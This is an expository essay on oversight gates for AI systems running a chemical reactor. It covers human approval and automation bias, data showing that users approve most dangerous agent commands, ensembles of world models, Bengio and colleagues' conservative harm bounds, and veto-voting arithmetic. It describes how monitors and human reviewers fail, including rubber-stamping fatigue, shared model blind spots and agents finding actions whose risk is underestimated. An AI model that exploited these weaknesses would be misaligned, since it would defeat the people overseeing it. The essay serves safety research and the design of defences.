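Suppose the verifier has approved the late-cooling schedule that peaks at 205 °C, and the command now waits for the engineer. She can serve as an independent check only under five conditions:

- She has information that does not come from the world model, such as laboratory records showing that nobody has tested the recipe above 193 °C.
- She is competent to judge it, so she knows why an untested temperature is dangerous in a mixture that contains sodium.
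- She has time to read the records before she must answer.
- She has the authority to refuse, and the command stays blocked until she agrees.
- She pays no penalty for refusing. If her manager counts lost batches against her, she will learn to approve.

If any one of these conditions is missing, $I$ can stay close to 1 for this error. For example, even a very good chemist has no grounds to object if she sees only the model's forecast, which is the hidden influence described earlier. Meeting all five conditions makes it possible for her to refuse, but it doesn't show how often she will.

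### Before, during and after the action

People can review an AI system's actions at three points. Approval before the action works as a gate. Supervision during the action works like a runtime monitor, except that a person is slower. An engineer watching the temperature could end a batch that drifts off course over half an hour, but she could not react in time to pressure rising by 32,000 psi per minute. An audit afterwards can prevent a repetition, though it cannot undo the harm already done. At T2, an audit of the fifth batch, which ran out of control, would have come 170 batches before the explosion.

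Developers who use AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a computer, combine these forms of review. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. The practitioners set limits in advance, watched the agent work and reviewed the results. How closely they checked depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task.

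Reviewing an agent's code can't replace reviewing its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. If an agent reads a password file while working, the finished code may show no trace of it, and even a careful code review would then miss it.

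### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other information contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested for it in 27 radiologists, who each rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for every scan. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

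| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the scan, so they had information that did not come from the AI. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists resisted it more often than the others, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

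The percentages may not hold in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured responses to supposed advice rather than to a working product. The experiment also used different scans for the correct and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the scans with wrong suggestions unaided.

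*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI product that marks suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the product missed. On these, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

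If $A$ is a miss by the AI and $B$ a miss by the reader, seeing the AI's output raised $P(B \mid A)$ from roughly 0.29 to 0.61. The readers' skill and the scans had not changed, but the human check failed about twice as often on the cases the AI missed.

The AI's false alarms did not have this effect. On 14 cases in which the AI marked something harmless, the readers correctly dismissed 39% with the AI and 21% without it. They could examine a marked area and reject it, but no mark directed them to a cancer the AI had missed. Eye tracking also showed slightly fewer fixations per second on those missed cancers. This is a problem for a reviewer at the reactor, because a wrong approval by the world-model check resembles an unmarked scan.

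Ten readers is a small sample, and nearly half the cases contained an AI error, far more than a clinic would see. In another study, reported by the Radiological Society of North America, 12 radiologists read scans from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, and detected cancer more accurately with AI support. The two results are compatible because an AI that is usually right can raise average accuracy even if it makes people worse at catching its mistakes. Only its effect on catching mistakes matters for $I$.

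Experience protected readers better in some other studies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of harmless brain scans unremarkable when they read them unaided, but only 23.3% when an AI had flagged an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable both times. But that study concerned false alarms, and the British readers were also experienced. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, which is more relevant to misses, misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents on malignant cases, while advanced residents who had completed a breast-imaging rotation stayed about as accurate. A developer should therefore choose competent reviewers, but can't assume that competence alone will make them independent.

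### How often people approve an agent's requests

Many AI agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Measuring their vigilance requires counting how often they reject the dangerous ones.

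Anthropic tested human review with 1,053 paid testers. During each coding session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, which Anthropic was about to make the default reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands.

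Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish this comparison, and programmers at work may do better than the testers, who were not protecting their own projects. Still, requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have cut the share of dangerous commands that got through only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, or about 5%. They caught 137 of the 937 that the classifier blocked, or about 15%. The testers never saw the classifier's verdict, so automation bias cannot explain why they caught a smaller share of the commands it missed. Those commands were probably harder for people too, as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's model, though six catches are too few to be sure.

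*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied people without software backgrounds as they supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven. This is a higher rate than Anthropic's testers achieved, but the tasks were very different, and some of the extra actions were harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people allowed.

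Some of Yan's participants first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who were asked to approve each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected already, but the experiment doesn't establish why they approved so many.

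An approval prompt can also leave out information a person would need to refuse. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), prompts show a command but not its effects on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports analysed, 31 involved uninformative approvals, and 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval.

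### The pilots in the Boeing 737 MAX safety analysis

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when a safety analysis relies on people to correct a machine. The aircraft's MCAS software tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on their control columns, but it pushed the nose down again if the sensor still showed too steep an angle five seconds later.

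Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", well below "catastrophic". The US National Transportation Safety Board explained the reasoning in a 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem at once, pull back on the column, trim the aircraft and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Its engineers tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. They did not simulate a failed sensor, which would have set off several other warnings at the same time.

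Boeing assumed pilots would react within four seconds, in line with federal guidance. A 2020 report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure revealed that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and described the result as catastrophic.

On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column began to shake, normally a sign of a stall, as the aircraft left the runway. The crew also received warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. According to the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, Boeing had not described MCAS, the software that was pushing the nose down, in its manuals for pilots. The crew countered it more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed against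 it less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Boeing had already issued a bulletin describing the fault. The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report shows that the crew cut electrical power to the stabiliser, as the procedure required. But they could not correct the stabiliser's position by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

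Neither crew suffered from automation bias, since both tried to counteract MCAS. Both had the authority to overrule it, but they lacked time, and the Lion Air crew also lacked the information that would have explained what was happening. The bad sensor was a common cause of failure, because it both triggered MCAS and set off the alarms that distracted the pilots who were supposed to correct it.

The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew met the same fault on the same aircraft. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut the power to the stabiliser and landed safely. But Boeing's analysis had assumed that pilots in general would respond promptly and correctly. After the crashes, the company changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once for each high reading, which made the aircraft depend less on pilots responding that way.

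### What regulators require

The mammography results show why the FDA's draft on AI asks companies to evaluate the person and the AI as a team. The British readers caught 71% of the cancers the product missed when they worked without AI, but only 39% when they worked with it. A developer who tested them only without AI would have overestimated how well they catch the product's misses. In an editorial on the study, two American radiologists similarly argued that evaluation should move from algorithms alone to complete diagnostic systems, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

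Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

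These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring, and the later one covers AI in products regulated by other EU safety laws.

Article 14 addresses competence and authority, but it does not expressly require a source of information separate from the AI. It also doesn't set the share of wrong outputs that overseers must catch. A company could plausibly satisfy the text with a trained engineer and a stop button without knowing whether $I$ is 0.1 or 0.9.

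### Review that does more than shift blame

Critics object that human review often protects the developer more than anyone else. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the reviewer a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a machine they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. The objection holds for any review whose effect nobody has measured. If the engineer at the reactor sees only the forecast, signing off makes her responsible for the explosion without making it less likely. But the objection doesn't show that review must be like this, and developers can change three parts of its design.

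The simplest change is to have reviewers judge before they see the model's output. Before seeing the forecast, the engineer would review the proposed schedule and the plant's records and write down whether she would run it. If her refusal blocks the schedule whatever the forecast shows, the forecast cannot change her decision. The British readers' 71% suggests what such a rule could preserve. The rule takes more time and produces more false vetoes, since the same readers also raised more false alarms without the AI.

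This change addresses the cause of automation bias more directly than better explanations do. Dratsch suggested in an interview with RSNA that systems could show the probability of each output, and that users should learn how the system reasons and feel accountable for their decisions. Probabilities help when they reflect the model's uncertainty. But a reactor model that leaves out the second reaction would give the 205 °C schedule a high probability of being safe.

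Developers can also insert test cases into the reviewer's ordinary work. The plant could occasionally send the engineer a dangerous schedule with a reassuring forecast, using a lock to keep the schedule from reaching the valves even if she approves it. If she is the only other safeguard, the share of these schedules she approves is a direct estimate of $I$. In the earlier example, the world-model check alone allowed one burst vessel every 10 years. An engineer who caught 13.6% of the dangerous schedules it missed, the same rate as Anthropic's testers, would extend that to about 12 years, and one who caught 90% would extend it to 100. The tests should continue as long as the developer relies on the result, because a reviewer who expects a test every week may pay more attention than one who has seen nothing dangerous for two years.

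Finally, developers can limit how much they ask people to review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as limited, so a system that requests approval five times may protect better than one that requests it 300 times. The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment supports this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report of an 84% drop in prompts from letting commands run without approval inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can affect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists other options, including review of whole plans and special warnings for irreversible actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual requests, though they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

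Reducing the number of requests is not enough. In Yan's study, participants with standing rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 and still approved more of the overreach. Someone also has to decide which actions reach the reviewer. If the world model selects them, it will leave out schedules it wrongly classifies as routine, and the engineer will never see the 205 °C proposal. The plant could instead send her every schedule that starts cooling later than in any batch it has already run safely. That rule needs only the proposed command and the plant's log, so an error in the world model cannot keep the proposal from reaching her.

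## Using several different world models

A second world model could check all the thousands of proposals that an engineer has no time to review. It makes the plant less dependent on the first model only if it can block an action by itself and is right about some actions that the first model gets wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition permits a set of world models, but such a set can amount to one larger model with the same blind spot.

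### Three ways to combine models

A developer who has several world models can use them in three ways:

- average their forecasts, with more weight on the more plausible models, and pass an action if the average probability of harm is below a limit;
- pass an action only if it is safe under every model in a set;
- ask separate teams to build models with their own data, code and verifiers, and let each model veto actions.

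Averaging the models' predictions combines the models into a single larger one. The gate then compares only the average with the limit, so optimistic models can outweigh a model that predicts disaster.

Requiring safety under every model prevents this. But usually one team chooses the set, one body of data determines which models stay in it, and one verifier checks them all, so a single mistake can affect the whole set.

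The arithmetic is the same with separate vetoes, because one objection is still enough to block an action. But no team can drop another team's model or reduce its weight, so the second model works as a gate of its own. The two models can still fail together, for example if both start their forecasts from the same faulty temperature reading.

### One proposal under three models

Suppose the AI system proposes the late-cooling schedule, and the plant blocks any action whose probability of bursting the vessel is above 0.01. The plant has three models: a standard model with one reaction, a hot model with the same reaction and more heat, and a two-reaction model that adds the reaction between sodium and the solvent to the standard model. The numbers are invented.

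| Model | Weight | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| Hot | 0.39 | 0.002 |
| Two-reaction | 0.01 | 0.3 |

The weighted average is

$$0.6 \times 0.001 + 0.39 \times 0.002 + 0.01 \times 0.3 \approx 0.0044$$

which is below the limit, so the action passes. The worst case is 0.3, so a gate that requires safety under every model blocks the action, as would a separate veto for the two-reaction model. If the developer first drops every model with a weight below 0.05, the worst case falls to 0.002 and the action passes again.

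Averaging assumes the weights are right. The two-reaction model would need a weight of about 0.03 to bring the average up to the limit. With a weight of 0.005, it could predict a burst with certainty and the action would still pass. The plant also has only one chemistry, so the risk doesn't average out over many batches. If the two-reaction model is correct, ten such batches have a 97% chance of at least one burst.

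The worst-case rule needs no weights and assumes only that some model in the set predicts at least as much harm as would actually occur. But one absurd model, in which the vessel bursts whenever a valve moves, would be enough to stop the plant. Developers therefore want a cut-off to exclude implausible models, and that cut-off depends on the weights.

A cut-off relies on the evidence to give the correct model enough weight to stay in the set. At T2 the evidence could not have done this. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight each model had before the data by the probability that the model gave to the data. No laboratory batch was hot enough to start the second reaction, so the standard and two-reaction models would have predicted those batches equally well. A thousand more batches at the same temperatures would have left their relative weights unchanged. The 1% is therefore somebody's prior opinion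 about an untested temperature, though it looks like a result of the data.

### A cautious bound on the risk

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out how low a cut-off has to be. They imagine a committee whose members have different theories that all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If that member is in the minority, a vote can approve a harmful action. But the highest probability of harm that any member gives is at least as high as the true probability. In practice some theories fit the data better than others, so Bengio and colleagues combine the worst case with Bayesian weights.

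Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, $P(\tau \mid D)$ the weight of theory $\tau$ after data $D$, and $h(\tau)$ the probability of harm that $\tau$ predicts for the proposed action. Bengio and colleagues first assume that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Under this assumption, the gate uses the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest $P(\tau \mid D)\,h(\tau)$. In the example, the three products are 0.0006, 0.00078 and 0.003. The largest belongs to the two-reaction model, so the gate uses that model's harm probability of 0.3 and blocks the action.

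With enough data, $h(\tilde\tau)$ is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof is short. Given enough independent observations, the true theory ends up with the largest weight. From then on,

$$P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tilde\tau \mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h(\tau^*)$$

and dividing by $P(\tau^* \mid D)$ gives $h(\tilde\tau) \ge h(\tau^*)$. The theorem does not give the amount of data required. It also requires the theories to make different predictions about the data, which the standard and two-reaction models do not do below 198.9 °C.

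An AI system that chooses its next action after seeing the last result does not produce independent observations. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, where $P(\tau^*)$ is the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the following holds for every action at every time:

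$$h(\tau^*) \le \max_{\tau \text{ kept}} h(\tau)$$

The proof tracks the quantity $1/P(\tau^* \mid D)$, which grows when the data make the true theory look less likely. Because the true theory generates the data, this quantity never increases on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price from which nobody can expect to profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true theory always keeps at least $\delta$ times its prior weight, and a cut-off below that level never removes it.

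If the two-reaction model is true and has a prior weight of 0.01, a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below $0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.0005$. The developer's cut-off of 0.05 was a hundred times too high.

The same reasoning applies to a broken gauge. One theory might define harm as excessive pressure and another as a recorded reading of excessive pressure. The two make identical predictions while the gauge works, so data from that period can't distinguish them. A low enough $\alpha$ keeps both theories, so if the true one counts tampering with the gauge as harm, the gate could block the first attempt to tamper.

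### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features raise the payout. The machine explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold, so pursuing high payouts conflicts with the agent's safety. The agent gets up to 25 pulls and learns about the hidden list from each payout. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each rule.

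The results depended heavily on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the gate kept many theories and rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions and little reward. When it was close to 1, the gate rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. In between, the gate did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes with fewer explosions and sometimes with more.

There were $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible lists, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee would require $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. The gate often overestimated the risk even at much higher values of $\alpha$, but mostly for less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, it usually underestimated the risk when $\alpha$ was large.

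The experiment cannot test the theory's most important assumption, because the true list was always one of the 1,024 candidates. Bengio and colleagues also list several unsolved problems, including that nobody can compute exact weights for every theory of a complicated environment. If a neural network estimates the weights, the agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

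Later work from the same group relies on a single predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) describes a "Scientist AI" that estimates the probability of statements about the world, including statements that an action will cause harm. A guardrail withholds any output whose predicted risk is too high. The predictor learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior, which averages over possible causal models. For the three models at the plant, a perfect predictor of this kind would report 0.0044.

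The main theorem in this work addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that systematically hides risks. It bounds the probability of this by $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training error, before training favours any of them. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The argument that both are small depends partly on never rewarding the predictor for the consequences of its answers.

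The guarantee is relative to the posterior, not the real world. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard, and they exclude honest mistakes due to missing data. A missing reaction at T2 would be such a mistake. Their design includes an "Explainer", which proposes intermediate statements for the predictor to evaluate, but they call it "not an independent source of truth". They leave the interaction of several predictors to future work.

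### When the true model is missing

*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) calls a list of models M-closed if it contains the true model, and M-open if the true model is missing and nobody can write it down. Bayesian averaging is optimal when the list is M-closed and the prior is correct. A list of models of a chemical plant is almost certainly M-open, since no set of equations describes every impurity and worn seal.

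Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only candidate theories are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. Each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% theory by 1.5. If heads lead tails by ten, the odds are $1.5^{10} \approx 58$ to 1, which gives that theory 98% of the weight. A lead of ten tails does the same for the 40% theory. After 1,000 tosses, there is about a 78% chance that one of these wrong theories has at least 98% of the weight. With more tosses, the weights keep swinging between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

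If heads stands for harm, the true risk is 0.5. A gate that takes the worst case over both theories uses 0.6, which is safe even though neither theory is true. But after a run of tails, a gate with a cut-off of 0.05 drops the 60% theory and uses 0.4, which is too low. The worst-case rule can still be safe without the true model if a pessimistic enough model stays in the set, but the proof no longer guarantees that one will.

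Under independent sampling, the weight goes to the theories whose predictions of the data are closest to the truth. For the reactor, the data come from the laboratory batches, so a theory can gain weight without accurately predicting the untested 205 °C schedule.

Stacking is an alternative to Bayesian weighting that chooses the weights giving the best predictions on data left out of the fitting. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) recommends it for candidate models written by a language model, since there is no reason to expect the true model among them. In such cases, Bayesian averaging can put nearly all its weight on a few candidates. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (2021) lets the weights vary across regions of the data, because a model may be useful in only some of them.

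Both methods can improve forecasts, and so can ordinary averaging. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) cites the view that averaging often predicts better than any single selected model, even when all the candidates are wrong. But better average accuracy does not put an upper limit on the risk of a single unusual action. Stacking would also need data from above 193 °C to learn which reactor model to trust at those temperatures.

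### Disagreement as a warning

If the true model may be missing, a developer needs some sign that the available ones are wrong. Developers often use disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models that usually differ only in their random starting values. Large disagreement suggests that the data did not determine the answer.

Disagreement between predictions can work well for ranking forecasts from most to least reliable. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, tested a published world model of a four-legged robot that makes five predictions at each step. Over 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and actual error was 0.90, where 1 means a perfect ordering. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), an earlier study of the same system, found that disagreement still tracked error after allowing for each recording's difficulty and how far ahead the model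 was predicting.

However, the size of the disagreement greatly understated the size of the errors. In a well-calibrated forecast with normally distributed errors, about 68% of outcomes fall within one predicted standard deviation. In Singh's test, only 4.6% did. If the errors were normally distributed around zero, their real spread would be about 17 times the predicted one. Engineers could use the disagreement to choose which proposals to examine first, but not to set a safety margin in degrees. The audit covers one robot walking on flat ground in simulation, so other systems may be better or worse calibrated.

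Disagreement can also become a poor indicator of error when an AI system tries something unusual. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, compared five separately trained models of a simulated running robot. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with error when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.027, or practically no relationship, when the actions were random. In tests that mixed familiar and unfamiliar situations, the correlations for two other families of models were 0.776 and 0.417. Adding a measure of unfamiliarity improved the ranking slightly in the original family and made it slightly worse in the other two.

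Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found that every member can agree and still be wrong. They studied the type of world model used in Dreamer, a learning system that plans in a compressed representation of camera images. When its forecasts started from unfamiliar states, they tended to drift back towards familiar ones. There the five members agreed about what would happen next, but the real system was in a different state. The equivalent at the reactor would be a forecast that starts from an overheating batch and drifts back to an ordinary one. All the members would then correctly predict how an ordinary batch continues. The drift can also make forecasts too optimistic when the familiar states are rewarding. Berger and colleagues treat their maps of the drift as observations rather than firm findings.

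A formula in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), a study of AI judges, explains why agreement is weak evidence. Suppose $J$ judges have errors with variance $\sigma^2$, each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, and no judge has a bias of its own. Their expected disagreement, measured as the average squared distance from their mean, is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

The expected squared error of the mean of $J$ judges is $\sigma^2\,(1 + (J-1)\rho)/J$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. With five judges and independent errors, the disagreement is $0.8\sigma^2$ and the squared error is $0.2\sigma^2$. If the correlation is 0.9, the disagreement falls tenfold to $0.08\sigma^2$, but the squared error rises to $0.92\sigma^2$.

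Finding a shared error therefore requires a comparison with something outside the group. *IMPLY* (2026) gives an example with a robot that pushes objects. Each predicted push implies a certain mass and friction, and sensible predictions for one object should all imply the same values. But a model that ignores the object can pass this test. Two real pushes were enough to detect such a model, and a score that included them had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.99 with the model's error. A similar check could compare the reactor models' predictions with the measured temperature early in each batch, although a reaction that starts only at 198.9 °C would not affect the temperature before that point.

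### Which differences between models matter

The fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that they make different errors. Kim and colleagues compared language models and found that Google's Text Unicorn and a Palmyra model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions were about 22% of the total, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

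Adding more models of the same kind may bring little benefit. *Wrong Together* (2026) tested how well disagreement among language models that simulate people's responses separated wrong estimates from right ones. The full ensemble scored 0.87 for differences between estimates, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and an ensemble with only one model from each family scored 0.88. Disagreement scored 0.16 lower for the estimates themselves. A bias that all the models share can cancel out when one estimate is subtracted from another, but it remains in each individual estimate. Similarly, several reactor models might all be right that one schedule runs hotter than another but wrong about whether the hotter one stays below the limit.

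When only one model is right, whether it affects the decision depends on how the developer combines the models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, while at least one model was right on 98.4%. Giving each model a veto would let a single correct objection stop a dangerous action, but a mistaken objection could also stop a safe one.

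For the T2 reactor, the useful differences between models are those that could have revealed the second reaction. Using two different network designs could expose a weakness in one of them, but neither this nor splitting the data would reveal a reaction that is absent from all the data. A more detailed model could divide the vessel into thousands of small cells and predict hot pockets that a simpler model averages away, but it would account for the second reaction only if someone included that reaction in its equations.

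Pairing an expert-written model with one learned from data seems more promising, because the two can fail for different reasons. The best evidence comes from weather forecasting. *Beyond the record* (2026) explains that physics-based models solve equations that don't change when a historical record is broken, while learned models depend on a few decades of past weather. Learned models might therefore do worse on record-breaking events, but the evidence conflicts. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that learned models did worse on record heat, cold and wind, while Olivetti and Messori found that they did slightly better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that learned models that forecast probabilities beat the leading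 physics-based system on record heat, including when compared against weather-station measurements.

These studies compare how well the two kinds of model forecast, but they don't measure how often both miss the same event. The two kinds are also not entirely separate. Many learned weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that a European forecasting centre made by combining observations with its own physics-based model. An error in that model could pass through the training data into the learned model.

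A model based on a different physical theory might have helped most at T2. A thermodynamic model could estimate how much energy the ingredients would release in any possible reaction, including one between sodium and the solvent, rather than predict the course of a batch. It would need no batch data, so the lack of data above 193 °C would not affect it. But it would give the same warning for every batch, since the ingredients never change. To use it as a gate, engineers would also have to measure the temperature at which each reaction starts.

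## Combining the vetoes of several gates

Every gate blocks some safe actions along with the dangerous ones. Suppose the reactor has a world-model check, a filter with fixed rules, a second world model and an engineer, and each can reject a proposed action. When only some of them reject it, the plant needs a rule for deciding whether the action goes ahead.

### Rules for settling a disagreement

There are four basic rules:

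- any-gate veto, where one objection is enough to block the action;
- k-of-n voting, where the plant blocks the action if at least $k$ of its $n$ gates object;
- priority order, where the gates have ranks and the plant follows the highest-ranked gate that has a verdict;
- escalation, where the plant holds the action until somebody else, such as the engineer, decides.

Any-gate veto is voting with $k = 1$. At the other extreme, where $k = n$, the plant blocks an action only if every gate vetoes it, so one wrong approval is enough to let a dangerous action through. Priority order has the same problem if the top gate approves or vetoes every proposal, because the lower gates then have no effect. It works better when the top gate covers only a few cases, as a filter with rules just for the hottest schedules would.

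Escalation can amount to voting. If two automatic gates decide whenever they agree and the engineer decides whenever they differ, the outcome is always the majority verdict of the three, but the engineer has to look only at the disputed proposals.

### The trade between misses and false vetoes

We leave the engineer out for now because she cannot review thousands of proposals. We assume that the other three gates are independent, and that each misses 1% of dangerous actions and vetoes 2% of safe ones.

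With any-gate veto, a dangerous action gets through only if all three gates miss it, which happens with probability $0.01^3$, or 0.0001%. The plant also blocks every safe action that at least one gate vetoes, which is $1 - 0.98^3$, or about 5.9% of safe actions.

If blocking requires two objections, a dangerous action gets through when at least two gates miss it:

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

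This is 0.03%. Replacing 0.01 with 0.02 in the same formula gives the share of safe actions that the plant blocks, about 0.12%. The table assumes 10 dangerous proposals a year, as before, and 5,000 safe ones.

| The plant blocks an action if | Dangerous actions missed | Average time between bursts | Safe actions blocked | Safe actions blocked per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its only gate objects | 1% | 10 years | 2% | 100 |
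| Any of three gates objects | 0.0001% | 100,000 years | 5.9% | 294 |
| Two of three gates object | 0.03% | 336 years | 0.12% | 6 |
| All three gates object | 3% | 3.4 years | 0.0008% | 0.04 |

Two-of-three voting does better than a single gate in both respects. Each year, any-gate veto prevents about 0.003 more bursts than two-of-three voting but blocks 288 more safe actions, or about 97,000 false vetoes for each extra burst prevented. If each false veto only delays a batch by an hour, they add up to 11 years of delay, which may be acceptable to prevent an explosion that kills people. The losses are far greater if each false veto ruins a batch.

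A fourth gate can improve the tradeoff between missing dangerous actions and blocking safe ones. If the plant blocks any action that at least two of four independent gates veto, it misses 0.0004% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.23% of safe ones.

Shared failures change the first of these figures most. Under the beta-factor model described earlier, a third gate hardly helps once a tenth of the misses have a shared cause. Any-gate veto then misses about 0.1% of dangerous actions instead of 0.0001%, or one burst every 100 years. Two-of-three voting misses about 0.12%, or one burst every 80 years. Any-gate veto still prevents more bursts than voting, by nearly as many as before, but most of the remaining bursts come from the shared cause, which neither rule can prevent.

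These calculations treat the gates as interchangeable, which hides a weakness of voting. Suppose the world-model check and the second model both rely on the T2 laboratory batches, so both wrongly approve the 205 °C schedule. The filter vetoes it because nobody has tested the recipe at that temperature. An any-gate veto rule would block the schedule, but two-of-three voting would let it through because the two models make the same mistake and outvote the filter.

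### How industrial shutdown systems vote

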